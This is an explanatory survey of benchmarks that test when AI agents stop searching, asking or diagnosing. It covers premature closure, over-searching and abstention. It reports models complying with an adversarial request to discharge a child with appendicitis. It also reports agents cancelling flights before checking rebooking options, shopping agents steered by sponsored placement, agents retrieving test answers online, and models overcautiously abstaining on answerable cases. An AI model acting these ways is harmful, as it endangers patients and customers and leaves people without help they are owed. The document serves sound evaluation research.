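Testers can rarely prove that a set of facts is enough to solve a real problem. They can for the MT-InfoSeek logic problems because the model receives every rule and can ask only about listed traits, whereas the agent investigating the shop's checkout has no complete list of possible causes. For open-ended tasks such as web searches, testers have to rely on annotators' judgement.

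Even the logic problems usually have more than one minimal sufficient set. The researchers chose one for each problem and didn't let models use the alternatives, though a real investigator could. Choosing different sets changed the results only slightly.

The replies are also more reliable than most real evidence. In the maths, logic and biology problems, a program produces the replies and never makes a mistake. In the medical problems, a language model writes them, and the researchers found clear errors in 7% of the 200 they checked. In one case, the model treated a question about the type of hair loss as a question about its duration. Real patients can also misremember, and logs can be out of date, so an agent may need to check a fact that appears to settle the matter.

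Models may be poor at questioning unsupported information when it fills a gap in a problem. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers added an unsupported statement to school maths problems. Some statements supplied a usable number, such as the price Wendi charges for something, while others were useless, such as where Wendi was born. All four models questioned the usable statements much less often than the useless ones. In MT-InfoSeek, a model that accepts whatever fills the gap does well, because every reply in most of the domains is true.

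Asking also carries no penalty, and every question counts the same. In the pelvic pain example, one missing fact is how long the pain has lasted, which takes seconds to ask, and another is the result of a laparoscopy, a surgical procedure. A doctor who is already fairly sure might reasonably treat the patient without the laparoscopy, but final sufficiency would count that as stopping too early. A tester could set a penalty for each question, as in the sampling games, but would then need to know how likely each answer is.

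Every MT-InfoSeek problem has something missing, so the test can't detect when a model asks questions despite already having everything it needs. Some of QuestBench's planning problems need no question, and a tester could add complete problems like these to MT-InfoSeek. The tester should report when models stop too late as well as too early, particularly if developers also train models on such problems, as they can with simulated consultations like MediQ's.

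## Scoring the search records of tool-using agents

No program can prove that a web search has found enough evidence, so testers have to judge from the agent's trajectory, the record of its search. They divide the trajectory into steps, label how good the evidence was after each one, and compare when the evidence became good with when the agent answered.

### Labelling the evidence at each step

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* introduces SeekBench, a set of labels and scores for agents that search for answers to factual questions. Experts labelled 190 trajectories containing more than 1,800 steps in total. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 trajectories from six agents.

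For each search, the labeller decides whether the result contains enough information and whether it is clear. A result is unclear if it could refer to several things, such as two films with the same title. A result that is both sufficient and clear puts the agent in evidence state 2, which counts as good evidence. A result with only one of these qualities gives state 1, and a result with neither gives state 0.

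Suppose an agent has to find out where the director of a film called *The Harbour* was born (the film and the director are invented):

| Search | What it returns | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|
| The film's title | Two films called *The Harbour*, and no birthplaces | 0 |
| The title and year | A page that names the director, Anna Reed | 1 |
| "Anna Reed" | A biography that gives her birthplace | 2 |

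An agent that answers after the second search has stopped too early, even if it guesses the birthplace correctly. One that makes a fourth search has probably searched more than it needed to, unless it had reason to doubt the biography.

These labels depend on the labeller judging each result against the original question, but SeekBench shows GPT-4.1-mini only one query and its results, and instructs it to judge whether the results answer the question implied by the query. The second search asked who directed the film and got a clear reply, so GPT-4.1-mini could put it in state 2 even though the birthplace was still missing. It could also give two pages low labels when each contains half of the answer. Showing the labeller the original question and everything the agent has found so far would be safer.

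The labels carry some information. The agents trained with reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, and 8.4% when they answered without it. But 31.6% is low if the evidence was sufficient, so either the agents reasoned badly or the evidence in state 2 was often insufficient.

An agent that runs experiments makes many claims along the way, and a tester can score each of them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) checks whether a result already in the agent's record settles a claim, and whether the claim goes beyond that result, for example by turning it into a general rule. Over ten runs, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.78 out of 1 on a score that combines these checks with two others.

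### Turning the labels into a calibration error

SeekBench compares each agent with an ideal one that always answers in state 2 and never answers in state 0 or 1. For each state, the calibration error takes the gap between the agent's answer rate and the ideal rate, then weights it by how often the agent is in that state:

calibration error = sum over states of (share of steps in the state) × |answer rate − ideal rate|

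Here is the calculation for two invented agents:

| Evidence state | Share of steps | Ideal answer rate | Agent A's answer rate | Agent A's error | Agent B's answer rate | Agent B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0.05 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0.06 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 0.08 | 5% | 0.19 |
| Total | | | | 0.19 | | 0.19 |

Agent A often answers when its evidence is poor. Agent B never does, but it also rarely answers when its evidence is good. They get the same score, and an agent that never answered would do only slightly worse, at 0.20.

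The same thing happens in SeekBench's results. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and now old, and the "few-shot" agent is the same model with worked examples in its prompt. Other researchers had trained the remaining four agents with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Never answered despite good evidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
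| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| Trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training cut premature answers by almost half, while failures to answer nearly tripled. Most of that rise comes from Search-R1, which was the least likely of the six agents to answer prematurely and by far the most likely to give no answer. It answered prematurely less than half as often as the few-shot agent, but its calibration error was higher.

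The overall error fell only from 0.329 to 0.309, partly because every step in state 2 that isn't an answer counts as a mistake. An agent that finds good evidence, spends one step thinking about it and answers on the next has an answer rate of only 50% in that state. Search-R1's rate was 8.5%, and the highest among the trained agents was about 21%. Some of the delay is real hesitation, but some may be ordinary reasoning.

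The paper's appendix also gives a figure of 76.5% for trained agents that answered before reaching sufficient evidence. This is probably a share of only the trajectories that ended in an answer, because it comes from an analysis of when agents answer that plots only those. The 35.3% is the share of all trajectories in which the agent answered without ever reaching state 2. The two figures would agree if the trained agents answered in about 46% of trajectories, since 76.5% of 46% is 35%. The 35.3% is the right figure for comparing trained agents with the base model, because the base model's 63.1% uses the same definition.

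In the timing analysis, agents also answered at about the same point whether or not they had seen good evidence, so something other than the evidence may have determined when they stopped.

An agent that searches too long and then answers raises neither error rate in the table. In one trajectory, an agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* in Britain. It found a page stating that the comedian Jack Dee had won, but decided that it needed to clarify which series the question meant and kept searching. It eventually answered "Jack Dee". SeekBench counts no error here because the agent had good evidence and did answer.

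### Forcing an answer after every search

Testers can also detect this kind of over-searching by forcing an answer after each search, as they do to plot a success curve. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) did this with Search-R1 on 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions mostly need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Search-R1 can make up to four searches, each returning three passages. Before the first search and after each one, Luo used a separate prompt, containing the question and the passages found so far, to force an answer. The agent never saw these answers, so they couldn't affect its search.

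Of the agent's 523 searches, 143 (27.3%), spread over 70 questions, came when the forced answer was already correct. On 60 of those questions, the agent still finished with the right answer, so the extra searches were only wasted. On the other 10, it finished with a wrong answer.

Luo then compared several ways of deciding when to stop:

| Stopping rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No searches | 18.5% |
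| Always one search | 34.0% |
| Always two | 43.0% |
| Always three | 46.0% |
| Always four | 47.0% |
| Search-R1's own choice (2.6 on average) | 46.5% |
| Earliest correct answer on each question | 51.5% |

No fixed number of searches did as well as stopping at the best point on each question. For questions that Search-R1 already got right, stopping at the earliest correct answer would also have saved a quarter of all its searches. The best stopping point can vary far more in longer investigations. In an example from *KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent with reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early and GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps without finding a correct answer. The trained agent found the answer at step 155. A limit of 100 steps would have prevented this, yet it would still allow many unnecessary steps on most HotpotQA questions.

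The 27.3% figure probably overstates how much Search-R1 over-searched, because a model can answer correctly without enough evidence. Search-R1 got 37 of the 200 questions right without any passages, from memory or by guessing. Up to 37 of the 143 searches counted as "unnecessary" could therefore be first searches on these questions, where looking for evidence was reasonable.

The 51.5% also overstates the agent's performance, because it counts a question as correct if any of up to five attempts matches the answer key. On a yes-or-no question, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 97% of the time. An agent working without the answer key could not count on reaching 51.5%, however well it judged when to stop.

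Luo then trained a small model to make this judgement. An early version that only classified the evidence as sufficient or insufficient became better at telling good stopping points from bad ones, but using it lowered Search-R1's accuracy from 36.5% to 31.5% on a set of 200 questions. Accuracy fell because the first "stop" ends the search, even if search budget remains, so one wrong "stop" outweighs any number of correct decisions to continue. A judge that wrongly outputs "stop" 10% of the time when the evidence is inadequate has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending the search too soon in a trajectory with four such points. *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents with misleading documents, derives the same formula for an agent that has met a false claim and must get through several stages of checking to refute it.

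Making the judge also list what was missing reduced wrong stops from 99 to 24. Luo then trained a version on more data and tested it on 800 other questions, where it cut searches by 3.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and in 27 of those the agent couldn't yet answer correctly. During validation, 10 of the judge's 11 "stop" decisions had been correct, but 11 decisions were too few to estimate its error rate reliably.

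### When someone else decides what appears first

A shopping request needs a different standard for what counts as enough evidence. If a user wants the cheapest laptop with a certain amount of memory, the agent has to find one that qualifies and gather evidence that no cheaper one does.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests this on nine simulated shopping sites. Each of its 52 main tasks has exactly one best product. The agent shops on a neutral version of the site and on a version that uses common commercial practices, such as sponsored placement and costs that appear late. The products and their true prices are the same on both. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the commercial ones. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

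To test the effect of placement alone, the researchers moved one inferior product from its usual position to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, it looked at the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Greater visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had already looked at the product in most runs before the move.

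Early stopping hurt performance most in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral version but in none of 50 runs on the commercial one. In all 50 failures, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's basic requirements.

Li and colleagues call this "premature search closure" and note that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample. But when a request has a single best product, even an unbiased sample is rarely enough. A page holds 24 products on average, so in a random order the best product would be on the first page only about 1% of the time. The 90% success rate on the neutral site must have come from a useful ranking or from searching further. An agent that relies on the ranking can do very well on one site and fail completely on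 another, and whoever controls the ranking can cause that failure by filling the first page with acceptable products that aren't the best one. A tester can expose this reliance by changing only the order of the results.

More reasoning helped in smaller shops. With about 70 products per task, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on the commercial site from 51.7% to 90.0%. A second kind of early commitment appeared when the search results showed a product's base price, but the price of the version the user needed was only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra at low effort bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the product whose relevant price was missing from the search results.

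The researchers then changed the harness so that the agent had to state the user's objective before browsing and verify its decision before buying. GPT-5.6-Sol's success in the largest shop rose from 0% to 80%, so it had been able to search much better than it did. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same harness on a set of smaller shops.

Repetition can also end a search early. In *EchoSpec* (2026), agents searched collections containing one or more "echoes", pages that repeated a false claim. With one echo, agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of trajectories, depending on the agent. With eight, they reached it in only 20% to 31%. In the eight-echo condition, agents that reached the primary evidence still accepted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% for those that didn't reach it. Agents were limited to four searches with three results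 each, so the echoes could also have taken up enough results to hide the primary evidence from an agent that didn't stop too early. A labeller should count the echoes as a single piece of evidence, like log lines that record the same failed connection.

### Asking agents how much they have missed

Li and colleagues read a sample of trajectories and found that agents often declared they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of the relevant information they had found, to test whether this more precise statement would be more useful.

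Each task hides the passages of one document, drawn from 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The agent sees only the summary and sends queries to uncover the rest. The researchers treat the document as a complete account of its topic, so they know at every point what share the agent has uncovered. With a fixed number of queries, the best of six models on the Wikipedia articles found 42.5% of the passages, and the best on the surveys found 29.2%.

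How the harness stored the evidence mattered at least as much as the model. gpt-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when given its full history of queries and results, and 42.5% when given each retrieved passage only once, without the history. The search tool also mattered, since a query about a Maserati's acceleration and weight retrieved three passages, one or none, depending on how close a match the tool required.

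The models' raw estimates were poor. Four of the six were less accurate than someone who gave the average share every time. Kim and colleagues therefore used conformal calibration, which turns an estimate into an interval by checking how wrong the model has been before:

1. Collect cases in which the true share is known, and have the model estimate it in each.
2. Record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
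3. For 90% coverage with n cases, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new estimate.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. The interval therefore contains the true share at least 90% of the time. This holds no matter how bad the model's estimates are, because worse estimates produce wider intervals.

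The intervals are very wide. For Wikipedia, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, needed a margin of 38 percentage points on either side of its estimate, so an estimate of 70% means only that it has probably found at least 32%. The other models needed margins of 46 to 74 points. Always guessing 50% would require a margin of at most 50 points, because an interval from 0% to 100% can't miss. Four of the six models needed more than that, so their estimates were less useful for this purpose than a constant guess.

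The suggested rule is to stop searching once the bottom of the interval reaches a chosen target. With a margin of 0.38, the bottom never rises above 62%, even if the model estimates that it has found everything, so the rule would never end a search for a user who wanted 80% of the information. Only overestimates cause early stopping, so a tester could get a tighter bound by calibrating on those alone.

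The guarantee also covers only the average case, and stopping points aren't average, because an agent that stops when its estimate is high will tend to stop where it has overestimated. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often gave near-complete scores when it had found very little. Kim and colleagues calibrated on artificial sets of retrieved passages, so a tester using the rule would need to recheck the coverage at the points where agents actually stop. None of the six models is recent, and newer ones may give better estimates.

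### Checking the scores themselves

A tester should check how well two independent labellers agree, but raw agreement can be misleading. If 80% of steps have insufficient evidence, two labellers who each apply that label at random to 80% of steps will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the labellers' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

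Agreement among SeekBench's experts averaged 0.81 across several kinds of label. Their agreement was 0.73 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.75 with GPT-5. A tester should also report agreement on sufficiency separately, because easy labels, such as whether a query repeats an earlier one, can raise the average.

The questions also need checking. SeekBench removed ambiguous ones such as "Who developed the CPU?", for which an agent had earned full marks by answering "John von Neumann". It also removed questions that agents could answer without searching. If an agent already knows the answer, a single quick search may be a sensible check, but it will look like premature stopping.

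Agents can still answer some questions from memory on harder tests. The answers to BrowseComp's questions are meant to be hard to find on the web, but *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could answer up to 44.5% of the questions without any tools. Each model remembers different facts, so a tester should repeat this check without tools for every new model.

Agents can also find a test's answers online. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on updating open-source software's user documentation after a code change. The real updates are public, and in an earlier version of the test, 31% of runs retrieved the original change that the task came from. The researchers now block internet access.

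The researchers found that recent agents still stop early. They examined 1,267 attempted updates from agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In 33.1%, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, it edited the first page that seemed relevant and left other affected pages out of date.

Some of the tasks need no update at all, so the test can also detect unnecessary work. On the 117 tasks that Liu and colleagues kept private, four of the seven agents did as follows:

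| Agent | Correct decisions, of 117 | Needed updates missed, of 82 | Unneeded updates made, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 98 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 3 | 25 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same number of correct decisions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were mostly unneeded updates to the documentation, while Claude Opus 4.8's were mostly failures to make needed ones. The two models ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference. If all 117 tasks had needed an update, GPT-5.5 would have looked like the best of the four models.

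## Testing with questions the evidence cannot settle

A tester who labels trajectories has to judge when the evidence became good enough. The tester can avoid this judgment by asking a question that no available evidence can settle. Any confident answer is then a mistake, however much the model read first. The model should decline to answer, or say what is missing and ask for it.

To write a question that the evidence cannot settle, testers can remove the right option from a multiple-choice question, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or ask about an event nobody can predict.

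### Premature closure in medicine

Many of these tests are medical, because doctors have long recognised premature closure as a cause of wrong diagnoses. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examines 100 diagnostic errors. The most common single cause was premature closure, which it defines as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Few of the errors came from lack of knowledge. But the researchers studied only wrong diagnoses, so they couldn't tell how often doctors stop just as early and are right.

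An experiment can make that comparison. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which included a misleading detail. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had been treated for prostate cancer five years earlier. Students scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 without a misleading detail. When one came at the start, they scored 0.11 and spent 11% less time per word. When it came at the end, they scored 0.17, but their reading time was not significantly shorter. This suggests that an early wrong idea made them pay less attention to what followed. However, the researchers told students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have increased the effect.

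### Medical questions with the answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 250 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 245 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from each question, and the prompt allowed the models to abstain. The models still chose one of the remaining options for 55% to 81% of the MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the AfriMed-QA questions.

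The researchers also used open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. On 861 of these, the models gave inappropriate answers 30% of the time on average. On 191 adversarial questions, which doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers, the average was 78%. The table shows these error rates with the ordinary prompt and with a "safety prompt" that encouraged caution:

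| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | HealthBench | HealthBench, safety prompt | Adversarial | Adversarial, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

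Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on MedQA and best on the adversarial questions, probably because the two sets test different things. The MedQA questions still describe the patient in full, so a model may identify the right answer, find that it is not an option and pick the closest one. One adversarial question describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asks for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied. The evidence was sufficient and pointed to surgery, so the models' mistake was to follow a dangerous instruction.

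The HealthBench average understates the problem because 250 of the 861 questions contained enough information, so answering them directly was correct. If none of those answers counted as errors, the models answered inappropriately about 42% of the time on the other 611.

The models answered vague questions without asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time when the questions were apparently low-risk, but only 5% to 36% of the time when they were possibly urgent. Handler and colleagues suggest that models detect signs of danger but not missing information.

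The two rates measure different errors, though. The model had to ask for clarification on a low-risk question, but on an urgent one it only had to send the patient for care, which it could do without detecting that information was missing. Some of the low-risk errors are also debatable. When a patient described recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending a follow-up. This response may be less useful than a clarifying question, but it doesn't commit to one diagnosis.

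The prompts and the marking may have affected the results too. The ordinary prompt for open-ended questions asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have made models less likely to ask questions. GPT-5.4 marked the answers for the main results, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 also marked them, and the two agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69), but two models can make the same mistakes.

For the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident. This lowered the average error rate from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, but it got fewer questions right when the correct option was present. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. The safety prompt for open-ended questions helped less, cutting error rates by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and 9 to 20 on the adversarial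 questions. It didn't make the models noticeably overcautious. With either prompt, they asked for clarification or urged further care on about 3.5% of the questions that gave enough information.

### Adding data that settles nothing

Irrelevant data shouldn't make a model more willing to answer an unanswerable question. Aggarwal tested this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* with 40 questions about whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Such short-term movements are close to a coin flip. Twelve models could give a probability, search the web for information available up to the day of the question, or say that the outcome was unpredictable.

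The models made a prediction 6.5% of the time with no data, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of the indicators that traders use. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate was only 3.5%, so obviously irrelevant data did not make them more likely to predict.

In a separate experiment with 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced the figures with the same asset's figures from other dates, so that they looked plausible but were false:

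| What the models saw | Made a prediction |
|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all figures real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, indicators false | 38.3% |
| Full panel, all figures false | 36.8% |

False figures raised the prediction rate about as much as real ones. Three Claude models account for most of the increase. They made predictions 1.4% of the time with a few real figures and 40.3% of the time with a full panel, whether its figures were all real or all false. Three other models nearly always made a prediction, and four never did, although one of those four produced mostly unreadable output.

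These predictions were rarely confident. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, even one close to 50%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the 54.0% in the first experiment to 7.5%. The test therefore shows that a panel makes models more likely to issue a forecast, but not that it makes them very confident in it. The forecasts were still less accurate than answering "50%" every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

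The models could recognise the problem when prompted to look for it. When asked to decide first whether the outcome was predictable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and the share of answers that made a prediction fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. With a prompt of similar length instructing them to be thorough, that share was 47.6%.

A tester also has to be sure the question is unanswerable. Aggarwal asked about rain ten days ahead as well, and the panel included a probability from a weather forecast. Such forecasts have some skill at that range, so a model that repeated the probability may have been right to answer.

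### When the agent can look for more evidence

The main objection to these tests is that they measure willingness to abstain rather than premature stopping, because the models often had no way to gather more evidence. They could not run another test on a patient in MedQA or find next week's prices by searching the web. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier abstention tests, and instead has models investigate cases such as accidents whose official reports left the cause undetermined.

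A model can respond well to evidence that it doesn't always look for. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let models inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%. Both models halted every time they inspected evidence that called for a halt. A test that handed them the evidence would have missed the difference in how often they looked for it.

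Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 tool-using models in simulated workplaces. Each of the 263 tasks has two versions that differ by one change. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, an agent may have to check the date of a policy document and then write a briefing from it. In the second version, the file gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

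An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this for 59.5% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 59.4%. Their errors were quite different:

| Model | Acted correctly when it should act | Held back when it should not act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |

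In 97 of the 263 tasks, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, so these tasks come closest to testing whether it gathers enough evidence. But in 74% of the cases where the agent failed to hold back on these tasks, it had already seen the problem in a tool's output, so at most about a quarter of these failures came from not looking far enough.

Some agents, however, acted before checking. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available, leaving the customer without a flight. A test that scores only the agent's final message could count this as a correct refusal, so Liu and colleagues also check which actions the agent took.

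*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) measures whether agents stop and how quickly. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the test adapts shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some are impossible, for instance because the shop doesn't stock the item. An agent has to search to find this out, but after some point more searching is wasted. The test can therefore reveal over-searching, which a single unanswerable question can't.

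Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, created a test closer to the beads task. They divided 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital into up to five sections and showed them to nine models one section at a time. After each section, the model could diagnose the patient, abstain, or ask for more information and receive the next section. Psychiatrists had marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified and identified the roughly 9% of cases that never contained enough information.

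When the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, models made most of their diagnoses too early. After reading the first section of the note, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it. Telling models to ask or abstain when necessary reduced early diagnoses, but the models then failed to diagnose many patients. When given the whole note and allowed to abstain, most models still diagnosed over 60% of the cases that lacked enough information. Mistral-3.1-24B made this error less often, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

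This design separates asking from abstaining, but it requires someone to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, a judgement that unanswerable questions avoid. In 90% of cases, the two psychiatrists agreed on whether a note contained enough information, but because most notes did, the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. The model also doesn't have to choose a useful question, because any request produces the next section.

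### Matched questions that have an answer

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on unanswerable ones, so these tests also need matched questions that the evidence does settle. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends such pairs. It also recommends recording the model's confidence as well as its decision, because a model that has learned to favour being responsive may answer even when its confidence is low.

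Including answerable questions is not enough if the score lets one kind outweigh the other. One of Aggarwal's sets had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones. On a score of the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a model that always declined would get 75 − 25 = 50. That is higher than the target of 42 that Aggarwal had set before training a model to decline. Aggarwal therefore used a different score:

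score = share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

A model that declines every question scores zero (100% − 100%), as does one that answers every question (0% − 0%). GPT-5.4 scored zero because it answered every unanswerable question at the fullest level of data. Grok 4.3 declined 87.5% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, so it scored about 88 percentage points.

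The answerable and unanswerable questions also have to be similar enough that the model can't tell them apart by their wording. In that set, all of the unanswerable questions contained the word "will", and none of the answerable ones did. A program that declined every question with "will" in it would have got a perfect score without understanding any of them.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) avoids this by keeping the question and the observed facts the same and changing only how complete the evidence is. One question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the conference's full index, the answer is no, but if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the model should say that it doesn't know. A model that always abstains or always answers "no" will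 therefore get one of the two versions wrong. The models tested often treated a partial list as complete when the text only implied that it was partial.

The same design would work for the agent in the shop. A database log with no errors is evidence against a database fault if it covers the whole period of the checkout failure, but not if it ends before the failure began. A tester could give the agent the same log entries with different coverage times and see whether it still rules out the database when the log ends too early.

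## Finding out why an agent stopped

Two agents can stop at the same wrong point for different reasons. One may overrate weak evidence, in which case a developer can work on how it judges evidence. The other may correctly rate its evidence as weak and answer anyway, so improving that judgement won't help. Psychologists have the same difficulty with the beads task, where several causes can produce the same number of draws. With an agent, though, a tester can copy the conversation and ask the agent questions in the copy.

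| Possible cause | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudges the evidence | Ask it in a copy whether each result was useful, and compare its replies with the truth |
| It misjudges what more evidence would bring | Ask for its chance of success if it continues and if it answers now, and compare both with what happens |
| It follows a clock or a deadline | Change the limit on its actions but not the evidence, and see whether its stopping point moves |
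| It clings to its first hypothesis | Check whether its searches could prove the hypothesis wrong, and what it does with contrary evidence |
| It judges correctly but doesn't act on the judgement | Check whether accurate judgements have any effect on when it stops |

An agent can have several of these problems at once. For example, the models that underestimated how many facts were missing from Huang and colleagues' logic problems may also have stuck with an early guess.

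### A search tool that fails on schedule

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' judgements, beliefs and actions separately. It gave seven agents questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. An agent could search the paragraphs, look up a keyword, or answer the question, and it had eight actions in total.

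The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. The tool always worked in one condition and always failed in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the sixth, it began to fail at the third result. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always giving up at the first failure or by never giving up.

The researchers measured judgements by asking the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful or useless. They measured beliefs in three of the models by asking, in another copy, how likely the model was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. They kept both replies out of the original conversation, where they recorded what the agent did next.

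The models' judgements were mostly accurate. Every model whose judgements were recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. All but Qwen2.5-7B also called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared. Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

After five results in a row that they judged useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five such results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory. Three smaller models were right 15% to 17% of the time when forced to answer, and at most 7% of the time when they kept searching. In these tests, a tool that had failed five times never recovered, so stopping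 was a better choice than it might be with a real search engine.

Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching don't explain the results. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chance of success if it continued, but the other two models made different errors. At 595 decision points, Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, but it answered at only 32, so if these estimates are meaningful, the model wasn't acting on them.

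*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) argues instead that an agent's own search history distorts how it evaluates new results, so it keeps opening pages from a query that has clearly failed. Zhang and colleagues' copies contained the full history, and the judgements were still accurate, which counts against this explanation when bad results are easy to recognise. In a harder version, the failed results were the question's own pages with the supporting facts removed. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 97%, so distorted judgement may play some part. But even after judging five results useless, the agents answered only 5% to 21% of questions.

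A similar gap affects the decision to use a tool at all. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares when models need a tool with when they call one, and finds that most mismatches arise when a model doesn't act on its own judgement of whether it needs the tool.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

Suppose an agent answers more often after five useless results than after one. It may be responding to the evidence, or it may just be more likely to answer at later steps, since five results take more steps to collect. Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations with a time-matched contrast, which compares decisions at the same step after different histories.

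Here is how it works for three invented agents that have each received four results:

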